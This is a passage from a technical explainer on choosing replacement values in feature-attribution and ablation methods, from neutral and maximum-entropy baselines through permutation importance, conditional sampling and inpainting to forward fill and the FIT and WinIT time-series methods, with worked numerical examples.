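Some researchers choose the replacement value based on the network's output instead of its input. Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, start from the threshold at which a decision changes. If a bank approves loans above a certain score, an input that scores exactly that gives it no reason to approve or reject the loan.

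For example, suppose the bank calculates a score as 2 × income − debt and approves scores above 80, with income and debt both spread evenly from 0 to 100. An applicant with the mean income and mean debt, 50 and 50, scores 50 and the bank rejects them, so the mean input is not neutral for this decision. Many other inputs score exactly 80, including an income of 40 with no debt and an income of 90 with a debt of 100. To choose among them, Izzo and colleagues move all the features together through the percentiles of their distributions, from the values that lower the score most to those that raise it most. In this example, income rises from 0 while debt falls from 100, until they reach 60 and 40 and the score is 80.

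Using a neutral input instead of the mean changes what the explanation measures. An applicant with an income of 70 and a debt of 30 scores 110. Relative to the mean, income contributes 40 points and debt 20. Relative to the neutral input, they contribute 20 and 10, which add up to the 30 points by which the applicant passed.

A continuous single-layer model always has such an input if its output only rises or only falls with each feature, the features have continuous distributions, and the model can produce the threshold score. For deeper networks, Izzo and colleagues treat every unit as a small model and work backwards from the output. The computation this requires grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

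They tested the method on 100 artificial datasets and on records of credit card clients, some of whom had defaulted. As they removed features, only the neutral baseline made the network's confidence fall steadily to zero on both kinds of data. Its confidence had to end at zero, because an input at the threshold has zero confidence by definition, so only the steady fall is evidence. When they retrained networks without the highest-ranked features, the neutral baseline did best on the credit data, but drawing baselines from the data did best on the artificial sets.

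Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, extends the idea of neutrality to classifiers with many classes. Entropy measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread:

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

Tan's baseline is the input that maximises the entropy of the network's output. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has the same probability. Tan finds the baseline by adjusting an input step by step, then uses it for every prediction by that network. Tan argues that black and grey images are uninformative to people, and averages are uninformative about the dataset, but either may still be informative to the model.

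To test against known answers, Tan built small tables in which only certain columns determined the label, and trained networks that classified them perfectly. He then tried each constant in the data's range as the baseline for integrated gradients. The attributions came closest to the correct columns near the constant with the highest entropy, and zero did clearly worse. On handwritten digits, where nobody knows the correct attributions, Tan compared against a consensus of several explanation methods instead. The best constant nearly coincided with the entropy peak for two networks. For two others, whose peaks lay far from zero, the best constant shifted in the same direction as the peak but matched it less closely. Zero may work well in some networks because their entropy peaks near it. The digit results are weaker evidence than the tables, because a consensus of explanation methods can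 be wrong.

Neither approach makes the substitute realistic. In the two-peak example, suppose the output rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 only when the feature is 1 or −1. Neither of these neutral inputs occurs in the data. Equal probabilities can also come from conflicting evidence. A picture that is half cat and half dog may get a score of 0.5 for each, even though it contains a lot of information about both.

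"Neutral" can also refer to the average prediction instead of a threshold or an even split. Hentschel, who also wants the question to determine the background data, recommends using a localised part of the observed data to explain why a model gave one output and not its unconditional prediction, which it would make without knowing the particular input. The mean input need not be neutral in either sense. In the loan example, the mean applicant's score of 50 is also the average score, because the model is linear, but it is 30 points below the threshold. In the two-peak example, the average prediction is 1 and the output at the mean is 0.

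### Zero and mean inside a network

Researchers make the same choice when they test a network's internal parts. In ablation, they replace some of the network's activations, the numbers it passes from layer to layer, to see what the network can no longer do. Activations have no everyday meaning, so it is hard to tell whether zero is an ordinary value for one. If an activation's mean is close to zero, replacing it with zero is nearly the same as replacing it with the mean. But when the mean is far from zero, setting the activation to zero also removes a constant contribution that later layers may depend on, whereas replacing it with the mean keeps that contribution.

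In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) compared the two in seven language models, using pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences that covered 67 features of English grammar. For each feature, they found the 1 per cent of units whose activations differed most between the two kinds of sentence, replaced those activations, and measured how often the model still gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

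In five models, the drops in accuracy from replacing activations with zero and with the mean were correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. Mean activations in the five models were about 0.0001 or less in magnitude, whereas GPT-2's were often clearly different from zero. The two replacements were therefore almost the same test in those five models, so the near-perfect correlations are weak evidence that the findings hold for any replacement.

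The correlations also don't show how the replacement value affected the control condition, in which the researchers replaced randomly chosen units. Replacing the selected units with zeros lowered accuracy by 7.61 points on average, while replacing random units lowered it by 1.68. With means, the drops were 7.88 and 5.82 points, so the difference between selected and random units shrank from about 5.9 points to 2.1. A tester who compared only the selected units would have missed this. The type of mean used may be part of the reason. Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe it as an average over all units in all layers, which may not be typical of any one unit.

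Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, made a more detailed check. They studied circuits, the sets of internal parts that appear to carry out a task, in five language models and six tasks such as addition and science questions. They built circuits from large components or from individual neurons, and used two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, to estimate which parts mattered. Their main experiments set the parts to zero, but for the check they replaced each part's value with its mean at each position in the text, taken over altered versions of the task's prompts. For addition, the altered prompts had the same wording but different numbers, so the mean kept what the prompts shared and removed the particular sum.

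In the table, necessity is the extra accuracy lost by removing a circuit instead of a random set of the same size, divided by the original accuracy. The specificity gap is how many more points of accuracy a task loses from removing its own circuit than from removing another task's.

| Circuit | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
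| Components, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Components, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The main conclusion, that neuron circuits are much more specific to a task than component circuits, holds whether the replacement values are zeros or means. The drops in accuracy under the two replacements had a correlation of 0.97 for components and 0.80 to 0.86 for neurons. The sizes of individual effects depended more on the replacement. For the neuron circuits that RelP found in one Llama model, necessity fell from 0.49 with zeros to 0.36 with means.

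### The constant that does the least damage

Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson proposed a different constant in 2024. As Li and Subramani describe it, the method replaces an activation with the constant that minimises the model's loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. In symbols, the constant is

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(output with the activation fixed at a),

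where L is the loss and the average runs over the data. No other constant gives a lower average loss, so any damage that remains comes from losing the activation's variation and not from a badly chosen constant.

The same rule works for an input. In the shop example, suppose the loss is the squared error in revenue, and one constant replaces the price in all three records. A price of zero gives an average loss of 23.3, and the mean price of 3 gives 13.3. The best constant is about 1.86, with a loss of 7.2. It is below the mean because an error in the price changes revenue more when the shop sells more items, and the shop sells most at the lowest price. Using this constant instead of the mean removes nearly half of the loss.

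In the two-peak example, if 1 is the correct output for every record, any constant above 1 or below −1 gives a loss of zero. The method then correctly shows that the model doesn't need the feature to vary. But 2 and 5,000 both give zero loss, so a minimal loss doesn't make the constant realistic either. The method also requires a search for every part under test. The tester should measure the damage on data that weren't used to choose the constant, or the damage will look smaller than it is.

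## Shuffled, sampled and generated values

A constant gives every record the same substitute. Testers who want substitutes as varied as the data can take them from other records. The best-known method is permutation, which shuffles the values in one column of a table and leaves the other columns unchanged.

The tester starts with records that have known answers and measures the model's average error on them. They then shuffle feature j, run the model again and subtract the old error from the new one. Write xᵢ for record i, yᵢ for its correct answer, L for the loss and π(i) for the record whose value record i receives. The importance of feature j is

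average over i of [ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with feature j from record π(i))) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) ].

One shuffle may be unusual by chance, so testers often average the results of several. The method is popular because it works with any model and takes little compute, since it needs no retraining.

In the shop example, the prices 1, 3 and 5 go with sales of 3, 2 and 1 items, so the revenues are 3, 6 and 5. If a shuffle puts the prices in the order 5, 1, 3, the model returns 15, 2 and 3. Over all possible shuffles, the squared error averages about 25.8, nearly twice the 13.3 from replacing every price with the mean. Both methods remove the link between the price and the record, but shuffling also adds the variation of the replacement prices. In a linear model fitted by least squares, this exactly doubles the loss. One feature's loss from shuffling is therefore not comparable with another feature's loss from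 a mean.

Shuffling avoids several problems with using the mean. A categorical input still gets a real category, and in the two-peak example the values +2 and −2 swap places, so the output stays at 1 and the measured effect is correctly zero. But a realistic value can still end up in an impossible combination. The shop has never sold 3 items at a price of 5, and the resulting revenue of 15 is more than twice its highest revenue.

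### Impossible combinations

Suppose two binary features, x₁ and x₂, are always equal, and each is 1 in half of the records. Let f return 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. On real data, f always returns 0. After x₁ is shuffled across records, each record has an even chance of holding two different values, so the average output is 0.5.

The shuffle correctly shows that f depends on x₁. That would be a useful warning if x₁ and x₂ came from two sensors and one might fail. But the dependence has never affected an output on real data, so it can't explain any of those outputs.

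The mismatched records that shuffling produces are also off-distribution, so a trained model has to extrapolate, giving outputs for regions where it had little or no training data. This is the central objection in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019), later published in a journal as Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021).

To show the effect, Hooker and colleagues generated data in which the answer was x₁ plus noise, while x₂ was correlated with x₁ but had no effect on the answer. They trained 100 random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and 100 neural networks with 20 hidden units each. The real records lay near the diagonal where x₁ and x₂ are similar, and shuffling moved many of them into the empty corners. A tree's prediction there is an average over training records near the point in either x₁ or x₂, depending on the tree's boundaries. The forests'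 predictions in the corners therefore varied with x₂, which made x₂ look important. The neural networks' predictions were similar near the diagonal but diverged away from it, which also raised the apparent importance of the features.

Hooker and colleagues ran a larger simulation with several features, including two with equal effects, x₁ and x₂. They generated 10 datasets of 200 records with independent features and 10 in which x₁ and x₂ had a correlation parameter of 0.9. With forests and neural networks, the correlation made both features look more important under shuffling. Hooker and colleagues compared shuffling with four remedies.

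| Remedy | What happens to the feature | Which model makes the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional importance | New values that fit the other features | The original |
| Drop and relearn | Removed | A new one, trained without the feature |
| Permute and relearn | Shuffled | A new one, trained on the shuffled data |
| Condition and relearn | New values that fit the other features | A new one, trained on those values |

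The four remedies ranked the features in the same order, apart from random variation, for forests, neural networks and linear models. Correlation between x₁ and x₂ lowered their measured importance under all four remedies but raised it under shuffling.

For a linear model with squared error, the reason is visible in the formulas. If β is the feature's coefficient, the expected importance per record is

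shuffling: 2β² × variance of the feature

conditional: 2β² × variance of the feature that remains once the others are known.

When two normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.9, knowing one leaves 19 per cent of the other's variance unexplained (1 − 0.9² = 0.19). A feature's conditional importance is then about a fifth of its importance from shuffling, even though its coefficient β is the same in both tests. So two nearly identical features can each look unimportant even when the model relies heavily on the information they share. Hooker and colleagues consider it most reliable to remove or shuffle such features in pairs and then retrain the model.

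The choice of method also matters on real data. Hooker and colleagues trained a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked important under ordinary shuffling but quite unimportant under permute-and-relearn, probably because other columns, such as the month, carry much of the same information. Someone choosing features by the shuffled ranking might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which could have harmed later analysis.

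An auditor who has to judge the model already in use can apply only conditional importance, because the other three remedies need a retrained model. That method requires a second model, which describes how the features are linked. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) also blame extrapolation and propose three alternatives to unrestricted permutation. One is a conditional version of the permutation test. Another uses knockoffs, artificial copies of the features that preserve the correlations among them. The third is a restricted version of ALE, a plot that adds up the effects of small changes to a feature.

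### Marginal and conditional sampling

The same choice arises when a tester wants to explain a single prediction. Shapley values require v(K), the output when only the features in K keep their original values. Let R be the remaining features, and let capital X stand for values drawn at random. Marginal sampling draws the remaining values from their overall distribution:

v(K) = E[ f(x_K, X_R) ].

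Here E stands for the average over the draws. Conditional sampling draws only values that are plausible given the features in K:

v(K) = E[ f(x_K, X_R) | X_K = x_K ].

If the features in K are independent of those in R, the two averages are equal. Otherwise marginal sampling can combine values that never occur together.

A tester can sample marginally by taking all the missing values from one randomly chosen record, which preserves the links among them, or by drawing each value from a different record. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate the difference with the product of two binary features that are always equal. The product averages 0.5 over whole records, but 0.25 when the two values come from separate draws. For the input (1, 1), the Shapley values therefore sum to 0.5 in the first case and 0.75 in the second.

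*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses the same pair of features to show how much the type of sampling matters. The model is f = x₁, which does not depend on x₂, and the input is (1, 1).

| Features kept | v under marginal sampling | v under conditional sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

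Each feature's Shapley value is the average of what it adds when it comes first and when it comes last. Under marginal sampling, x₁ adds 0.5 in either position and x₂ adds nothing, so their values are 0.5 and 0. Under conditional sampling, keeping x₂ = 1 guarantees that x₁ is also 1, so whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing. Both features therefore get 0.25, even though the model never uses x₂.

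### The dispute over which to use

Janzing and colleagues regard the credit for x₂ as a mistake. They distinguish a real attribute, such as a person's height, from the number that someone enters into the model. A person's height and weight have common causes, but they are separate inputs to the model, so a tester can change one and leave the other alone. Setting the inputs in K to chosen values and averaging the output gives exactly the marginal average. The conditional average is the average output when those values are observed rather than set, so it also includes the influence of correlated inputs.

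This argument applies to KernelSHAP, a widely used program. In theory, SHAP uses conditional sampling, but KernelSHAP samples marginally because that is easier. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal average, intended as an approximation, is the right quantity, and that bringing it closer to the conditional average makes it worse.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) made such an effort in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. They treat v(K) as an estimate of the model's output from only the features in K. The conditional average is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error. On this view, x₂ deserves credit in the example because knowing it is enough to predict the output.

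Each side tested its method against its own definition of the truth, so the results measure how accurately each program computes its target but can't establish which target is right. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and defined a feature's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the mean. Like marginal sampling, this definition gives zero to any feature the model doesn't use. Aas and colleagues took the conditional Shapley values as the truth. In one of their tests, with ten features, KernelSHAP had an average error of 1.182, compared with 0.199 for their best method.

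Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, offer better evidence for conditional sampling, from a task in which the data determined the right answer. They generated 10,000 records, each with 20 features and a hidden value of 0 or 1. In 99 per cent of the records, all the features were noisy readings of the hidden value. In the other 1 per cent, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. They trained a model to detect the outliers, which it did with perfect accuracy, and counted an explanation as correct only if those five features had the five highest scores.

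Marginal sampling gave wrong explanations for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional sampling made far fewer errors. Mixing values from different records breaks the usual relationships among features, so marginal sampling created new outliers and measured the model's response to those. The result is strong evidence for models that detect unusual combinations, but weaker evidence for models that add up separate effects, where an unusual combination may be harmless.

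Frye and colleagues also trained a network on US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when the recorded sex changed. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5 per cent of people and was equally accurate. The importance of sex fell to zero under marginal sampling, but the explanations of the two networks stayed similar under conditional sampling.

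Frye and colleagues conclude that marginal sampling can hide a bias, because other features can carry the same information as sex. By Janzing and colleagues' definition, though, zero is the correct score for an input that no longer affects the output. An auditor needs the marginal result to learn whether the network uses the sex column, and something closer to the conditional result to learn whether its predictions still vary with sex. The conditional result doesn't show, however, whether the network infers sex or uses features that happen to be correlated with it.

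Conditional scores can also describe the data more than the model. Frye and colleagues predicted whether people had taken LSD from whether they had taken each of ten other drugs, and trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 possible sets of these features. The average gain in accuracy from adding a feature matched its conditional Shapley value in a single model trained on all ten features. Conditional scores are useful for learning which features are informative, but two accurate models that use different features could get the same explanation.

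Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on ten features from the records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the features, but conditional sampling also gave non-zero scores to the other seven. If the law had prohibited using one of those seven, an auditor might have wrongly concluded that the model used it.

They also show that a feature's conditional score can fall when the feature and the model's output both rise. Let f = 100x + y, and let the records (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) be equally common. The conditional Shapley value of y is about 16.1 for the input (1, 0) and about −7.9 for (1, 1), although y and the output are both higher for (1, 1). In these data y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, so observing y = 0 implies that x adds 100 to the output.

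Duplicated features cause another difficulty, which *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* works out in general terms. For example, let f be the product of two independent features, A and B, each with mean zero. At A = 3 and B = 2, the output is 6 and each feature has a conditional Shapley value of 3. If the table also contains an exact copy of B, the values become 4 for A and 1 each for B and its copy. The function and its outputs are the same, but A now has twice the credit of B and its copy together. An audit's result could therefore depend on whether the auditor counts a redundant column as a feature.

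The same paper calls the choice a "catch-22", because marginal sampling has a serious drawback too. Suppose x₃ is always the product of x₁ and x₂ in a dataset. Marginal sampling will almost always produce records that break this rule, and the model's response to them may be unrelated to the real input. A model can behave differently on recognisably artificial inputs, so an audit that uses them can miss its normal behaviour.

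Testers can settle part of the dispute by stating their question. Marginal sampling is the right choice for finding whether the function responds to an input, and conditional sampling for finding how much information a feature gives about the output. The remaining disagreement is about reliability. Frye and colleagues point out that even someone who wants to know how the function uses its inputs learns little from a network's erratic behaviour on spliced records. This objection is strongest when features are closely linked and the network is complex, and it does not apply when the features are independent.

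### Expected gradients

Sampling also helps with integrated gradients, where a single substitute input can distort every score. In *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) proposed expected gradients, a method that averages integrated gradients over substitutes drawn from the data. Real images differ from each other at most pixels, so a pixel rarely scores zero just because it matches its substitute.

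Computing a full integral for each substitute would take a long time. Expected gradients avoid this by drawing a real input x′ and a random position α between 0 and 1 together, and averaging over many draws:

EGᵢ = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ].

Each draw requires only one gradient, at one point on the line between x′ and x. The scores add up to the difference between f(x) and the average output on the data.

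For the shop's record with a price of 3 and sales of 2, the substitutes are the three records (1, 3), (3, 2) and (5, 1). Relative to these, integrated gradients give price scores of 5, 0 and −3, which average 2/3, and sales scores of −2, 0 and 4, which also average 2/3. The two averages add up to 4/3, the difference between this record's revenue of 6 and the three records' average of 14/3. The average scores are small because large positive and negative scores nearly cancel, so a tester should also look at the spread of the scores.

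Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with integrated gradients, plain gradients and random scores on artificial data with correlated features. They used 18 measures, which replaced features with means, resampled values or estimated values. Expected gradients did best on 17 of them. Its lead over integrated gradients was usually small, for example 3.731 against 3.667. All 18 measures used the same kind of data, so they provide less evidence than 18 separate experiments would.

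Expected gradients do not depend on one arbitrary baseline, but they still run the network on points between two inputs. The midpoint between two photographs looks like a double exposure, and the network's training data may not have included such images.

*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) extends the averaging to other attribution methods, including Shapley values. It mentions adding random noise to x itself as a common alternative to using real data. If the noise is small, the substitutes are all near-copies of x, so the scores measure the effect of small disturbances rather than the difference from a typical input.

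### Estimating plausible values in a table

Conditional sampling is easy to define but hard to carry out. The obvious method is to find other records with the same values in K and copy their remaining values. But if K includes blood pressure, recorded so precisely that no two patients share a value, no other record will match. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every value is unique, all features get equal scores whatever the model does, because keeping any one feature identifies the record and so determines the output. They point out that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would cause this. Counting similar values as matches helps, but the scores then depend on how similar the values have to be.

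Aas and colleagues tried several other ways. The simplest assumes that the features follow a joint normal distribution. For two features with means μ₁ and μ₂, standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the plausible values of X₂ given x₁ then have

mean μ₂ + ρ(σ₂/σ₁)(x₁ − μ₁) and standard deviation σ₂√(1 − ρ²).

Suppose heights average 170 cm and weights average 70 kg, with standard deviations of 10 cm and 10 kg and a correlation of 0.8. For a person 190 cm tall, the method draws weights around 86 kg with a standard deviation of 6 kg. Marginal sampling would draw weights around 70 kg and would often pair a height of 190 cm with a weight of 60 kg.

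Another method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It measures the distance D between the features in K and those of each training record, and gives the record the weight

w = exp(−D² / 2σ²),

where σ now sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. A small σ uses only the closest records, which makes the estimate noisy. A very large σ gives all records the same weight, which is marginal sampling. The two kinds of sampling are therefore the ends of a scale, and a program that claims to sample conditionally may in practice be somewhere in between.

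In the test with ten features, the normal distribution had an error of 0.377 and the weighted records had an error of 0.307. The lowest error, 0.199, came from using the weighted records when K had up to three features and the normal distribution when it had more. Close matches are harder to find as more features have to match.

Aas and colleagues then applied this combination to a model that predicts mortgage defaults from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. The scores agreed closely with KernelSHAP's for two features that were almost independent of the rest, but were very different for two that were linked to many others. For one customer, the group of features that raised the predicted risk most under conditional sampling lowered it most according to KernelSHAP. Nobody knows the correct scores for this customer, but a bank that had to explain its decision could have given opposite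 reasons depending on the method it used.

For data with many features, Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to generate the missing values. One part of the network compresses each complete record into a few numbers, and another reconstructs the record from them. A third part learns to estimate the same numbers from the visible features alone. To fill in missing values, the network estimates the numbers, adds random variation and reconstructs a complete record. Similar generators exist for time series.

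They also tested a method that needs no substitute values. It trains a second model, the surrogate, to predict the original model's output from the visible features, with a marker in place of the hidden ones. The table shows the average squared difference between the original model's output on the complete record and the estimate from the visible features.

| Data | Marginal sampling | Generated values | Surrogate |
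|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone (shellfish) | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

The conditional average minimises this error by definition, so marginal sampling was bound to do worse than a good conditional method. Comparing the generator with the surrogate is more useful. For the drug data, the researchers could calculate the lowest possible error, 0.0436, and the surrogate came close to it, but the generator did not. A test that uses generated values therefore tests the generator as well as the model. The surrogate's weakness is that it estimates the original model's behaviour without running it on partial inputs.

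### Generated fills for images

For images, the generator is usually an inpainting model, trained on many pictures to fill a missing region so that it matches the surroundings. The model continues lines and textures across the edge of the gap, so the result often looks like an ordinary photograph, without the sharp borders of a black square. In effect, the model samples the missing pixels conditional on the surrounding ones.

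*What Do They See?* (Panda, Maia and colleagues, 2026) uses inpainting to find which objects influence a self-driving model. Its method, Counterfactual Vision Action Analysis, removes one object at a time from a photograph taken by the car's front camera. One program detects the objects, another traces their outlines, and Google's Gemini image tool replaces each object with background. The researchers chose inpainting over flat colours and blurring so that the model would respond to the object's absence and not to the marks of editing.

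They applied the method to 210 street scenes from Boston and Singapore, which produced 3,062 pairs of original and edited images. The model under test, Alpamayo 1, predicts the car's path as a series of points, and its predictions contain some randomness. The researchers therefore averaged several predicted paths for each image. They measured the effect of removing an object by the average distance between the two mean paths:

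deviation = (1/T) Σₜ ‖ p̄ₜ(edited) − p̄ₜ(original) ‖,

where p̄ₜ is the mean predicted position at time step t and T is the number of steps.

Many of the results fit what a driver would expect. Cars had the largest effect in 37 per cent of scenes, people in 23 per cent and traffic lights in 20 per cent. Traffic lights had a larger average effect than cars or people, although they take up little of the image. Where the researchers could identify the colour, removing a red light moved the path by 0.76 metres on average and removing a green one by 0.23 metres. But in one scene the object with the largest effect was a tennis racket, which may be a detection error.

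The rankings within a scene were unstable. When the researchers ran the model three times with different random seeds, fewer than 6 per cent of objects kept the same rank, and only about 40 per cent of those in the top three stayed there. Panda and colleagues infer that the model rarely relies on a single object. Alternatively, many of the effects may have been no larger than the model's random variation. Comparing repeated runs on the unedited image would help distinguish between these explanations.

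The size of the fill also complicates the results. The highest-ranked objects covered 38,706 pixels on average, compared with 13,932 for those ranked second. Panda and colleagues conclude that larger objects have more influence, which is plausible, but removing a larger object also means filling in more of the image with invented content that might affect the model's output. Filling an equally large area of empty road would show how much of the effect comes from the editing.

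The rest of the input was unrealistic because the researchers set the images from the other five cameras to zero and gave the model a single still picture. They did this for both the original and the edited images, so the comparison was fair. But the results apply to planning with one working camera, and the model might rely on different objects when it has all six.

Even a perfect fill can restore the information that the tester meant to remove. In the example of f = x₁ with two equal features, a perfect generator infers x₁ = 1 from x₂ = 1. The output doesn't change, so the measured effect is zero, although x₁ is the only feature that the model uses. Similarly, if a tester removes a car from a photograph but leaves its shadow, the inpainting model may draw another car above the shadow. If the tester removes half of a stop sign, the inpainting model can reconstruct it from the other half.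 A region with a small measured effect may therefore still be important, because the fill may have restored what was removed.

A fill can also add information. An inpainting model may add a parked van or a road marking that changes the car's path for reasons unrelated to the removed object. If it replaces a lorry with an empty lane, it adds evidence that the way is clear, although the original image did not show what was behind the lorry. Likewise, removing a red light produces a junction without a signal. This image can be used to test what the car would do if the light were absent, but not what it would do if the camera could not see the light.

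Drawing several fills for each gap would show how much the result depends on the particular fill, but it would not reveal an error that all the fills share. For example, the generator might always paint an empty lane.

Another driving study, *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), used human judgments to choose its removal method. It removes the objects mentioned in each driving model's written reasoning and tracks them through the video so that they do not reappear in other frames. Human judges can catch a leftover shadow or a van that the fill added, but they are less likely to notice faint traces of editing that a network might detect. A fill that looks natural to people therefore still needs testing on the model itself.

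## Repeating the last frame or measurement

Neighbouring frames in a video or measurements in a time series tend to be similar, so testers can often find a realistic substitute without a generator. Forward fill, which video researchers also call temporal freezing, replaces a missing frame or measurement with the most recent one the tester kept. If frames 4 and 5 of a clip are under test, the model receives frames 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 6 and so on. When nothing precedes the gap, testers usually repeat the first frame after it.

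Most video classifiers accept only a fixed number of frames, so a tester can't just cut some out. Play Fair, a method that Will Price and Dima Damen published in 2020, gets around this by building another model that accepts clips of any length. Wijayasingha (2026) points out in *Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding* that its explanations then describe the new model, not the original. Forward fill keeps the original model and the clip's length, and it uses only real frames from the same video. A grey or black frame makes the scene vanish and reappear, and a network that responds to motion may respond to the flash.

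The same rule works for measurements, so a patient's missing heart rate is replaced with the value from the hour before. Analysts often fill real gaps in medical records this way before they train a model, so the training data already contains carried-forward values. But several identical readings in a row may then indicate a gap, and gaps can be informative, for example when a blood test is missing because doctors did not order it.

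### False stops and jumps

Forward fill also adds a claim about movement. Suppose a model predicts an object's next position by adding its last step to its last position:

f = x₄ + (x₄ − x₃) = 2x₄ − x₃.

For the positions 0, 1, 2, 3, the prediction is 4. The table shows what happens when different values replace the last position.

| Substitute for the last position | Value | Prediction | Effect |
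|---|---|---|---|
| Previous position (forward fill) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Position extrapolated from the past | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Mean of the four positions | 1.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 | 6 |

Forward fill lowers the prediction by two units, one because the position is out of date and one because the object appears to have stopped. The second unit is an error that the substitute introduced, since the earlier frames still show the object moving at one unit per frame.

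The extrapolated value changes nothing, because the last frame added nothing that the past did not predict. This does not mean that the model ignores the frame, which has the largest weight in the formula. If the object had jumped to 5 instead, the prediction would have been 8, and the extrapolated value of 3 would have reduced it to 4. In general, the effects are

forward fill: 2(x₄ − x₃)

extrapolation: 2(x₄ − 2x₃ + x₂).

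Forward fill measures the effect of any movement since the previous frame, while extrapolation measures only the effect of unexpected movement. If the object stands still, both substitutes equal the original and both effects are zero.

Repeating a value in the middle of the sequence creates a different error. If the tester replaces the third position with the second, the sequence becomes 0, 1, 1, 3. The object seems to stop and then jump two units, and the prediction rises to 5. Interpolating between the neighbours would avoid the jump, but it would restore the 2 that the tester meant to remove.

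Slowly changing measurements cause a similar problem. Suppose a patient has had a temperature of 39.5°C for two days and a model predicts a high risk of death because of it. Carrying the previous hour's reading forward leaves the fever in place, so the output doesn't change and temperature looks unimportant. To remove the fever, the tester has to replace every reading since it began with one from before it.

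### FIT

A generator that predicts the present from the past can avoid the false stop. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, use one in FIT, short for Feature Importance in Time. FIT is for models that update a prediction as new measurements arrive, and it scores how well each new measurement accounts for the latest change. For each time step t, it works as follows:

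1. Run the model on all measurements up to t, and again on those up to t − 1.
2. Keep the current value of the feature under test. Draw the other current values from a generator that has learned how the measurements develop, conditioning on the past and on the value kept.
3. Run the model on this partly generated input, repeat with new draws and average the predictions.
4. Compare the three predictions.

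FIT therefore puts the substitutes in the features that are not under test, unlike most removal methods. It compares predictions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log[P(y)/Q(y)],

which is zero when P and Q are identical. The score is

I = KL(full‖past) − KL(full‖past and tested value).

For example, suppose the latest hour of data raises a patient's predicted risk of death from 10 to 50 per cent, and the average risk is 40 per cent when the model receives the new heart rate with generated values for everything else. The divergence from the 50 per cent prediction is 0.51 for the 10 per cent prediction and 0.02 for the 40 per cent prediction. Heart rate scores the difference, 0.49, which is close to the maximum of 0.51. A blood test that leaves the risk at 10 per cent on its own scores zero, and one that lowers it to 5 per cent scores −0.32.

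When the latest data do not change the prediction, the first divergence is zero and no feature can have a positive score. FIT would give no explanation for the patient whose fever and high risk are both steady, because it explains changes in risk rather than its level.

Tonekaboni and colleagues tested FIT on artificial data in which a hidden state determined which feature was relevant. An observation counted as correct if it was the relevant feature's value at the moment the state changed. FIT ranked a correct observation above an incorrect one about 80 per cent of the time, compared with at most 57 per cent for the other methods. On simpler data, where the task was to find a spike, drawing substitutes from each feature's overall distribution worked about as well as FIT.

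They also used the records of about 40,000 intensive care patients, for which nobody knows the correct scores. They removed the 50 observations that each method ranked highest and measured how much accuracy the model lost. FIT caused the largest loss for a model that predicts death, but several other methods caused larger losses than FIT for a model that predicts treatments such as ventilation. The test included only patients whose predictions changed greatly or showed a high likelihood of treatment, and choosing patients by large changes favors FIT because it explains changes in predictions. The researchers removed observations by carrying earlier measurements forward, so their evaluation of FIT depended on forward fill.

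### WinIT

FIT can miss a measurement that takes time to affect the prediction. Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, showed this by changing the spike data so that the correct label switched two steps after the spike. FIT's score on a measure of precision, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.803 to 0.002. FIT treats past measurements as known, and the spike is in the past by the time the prediction changes.

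Their extension, WinIT (Windowed Feature Importance in Time), removes a feature over several steps at once. Let i(a, b) be the change in the prediction at step b when generated values replace the feature from step a to step b. The importance of the measurement at step a for a later prediction at b is

I(a, b) = i(a, b) − i(a + 1, b).

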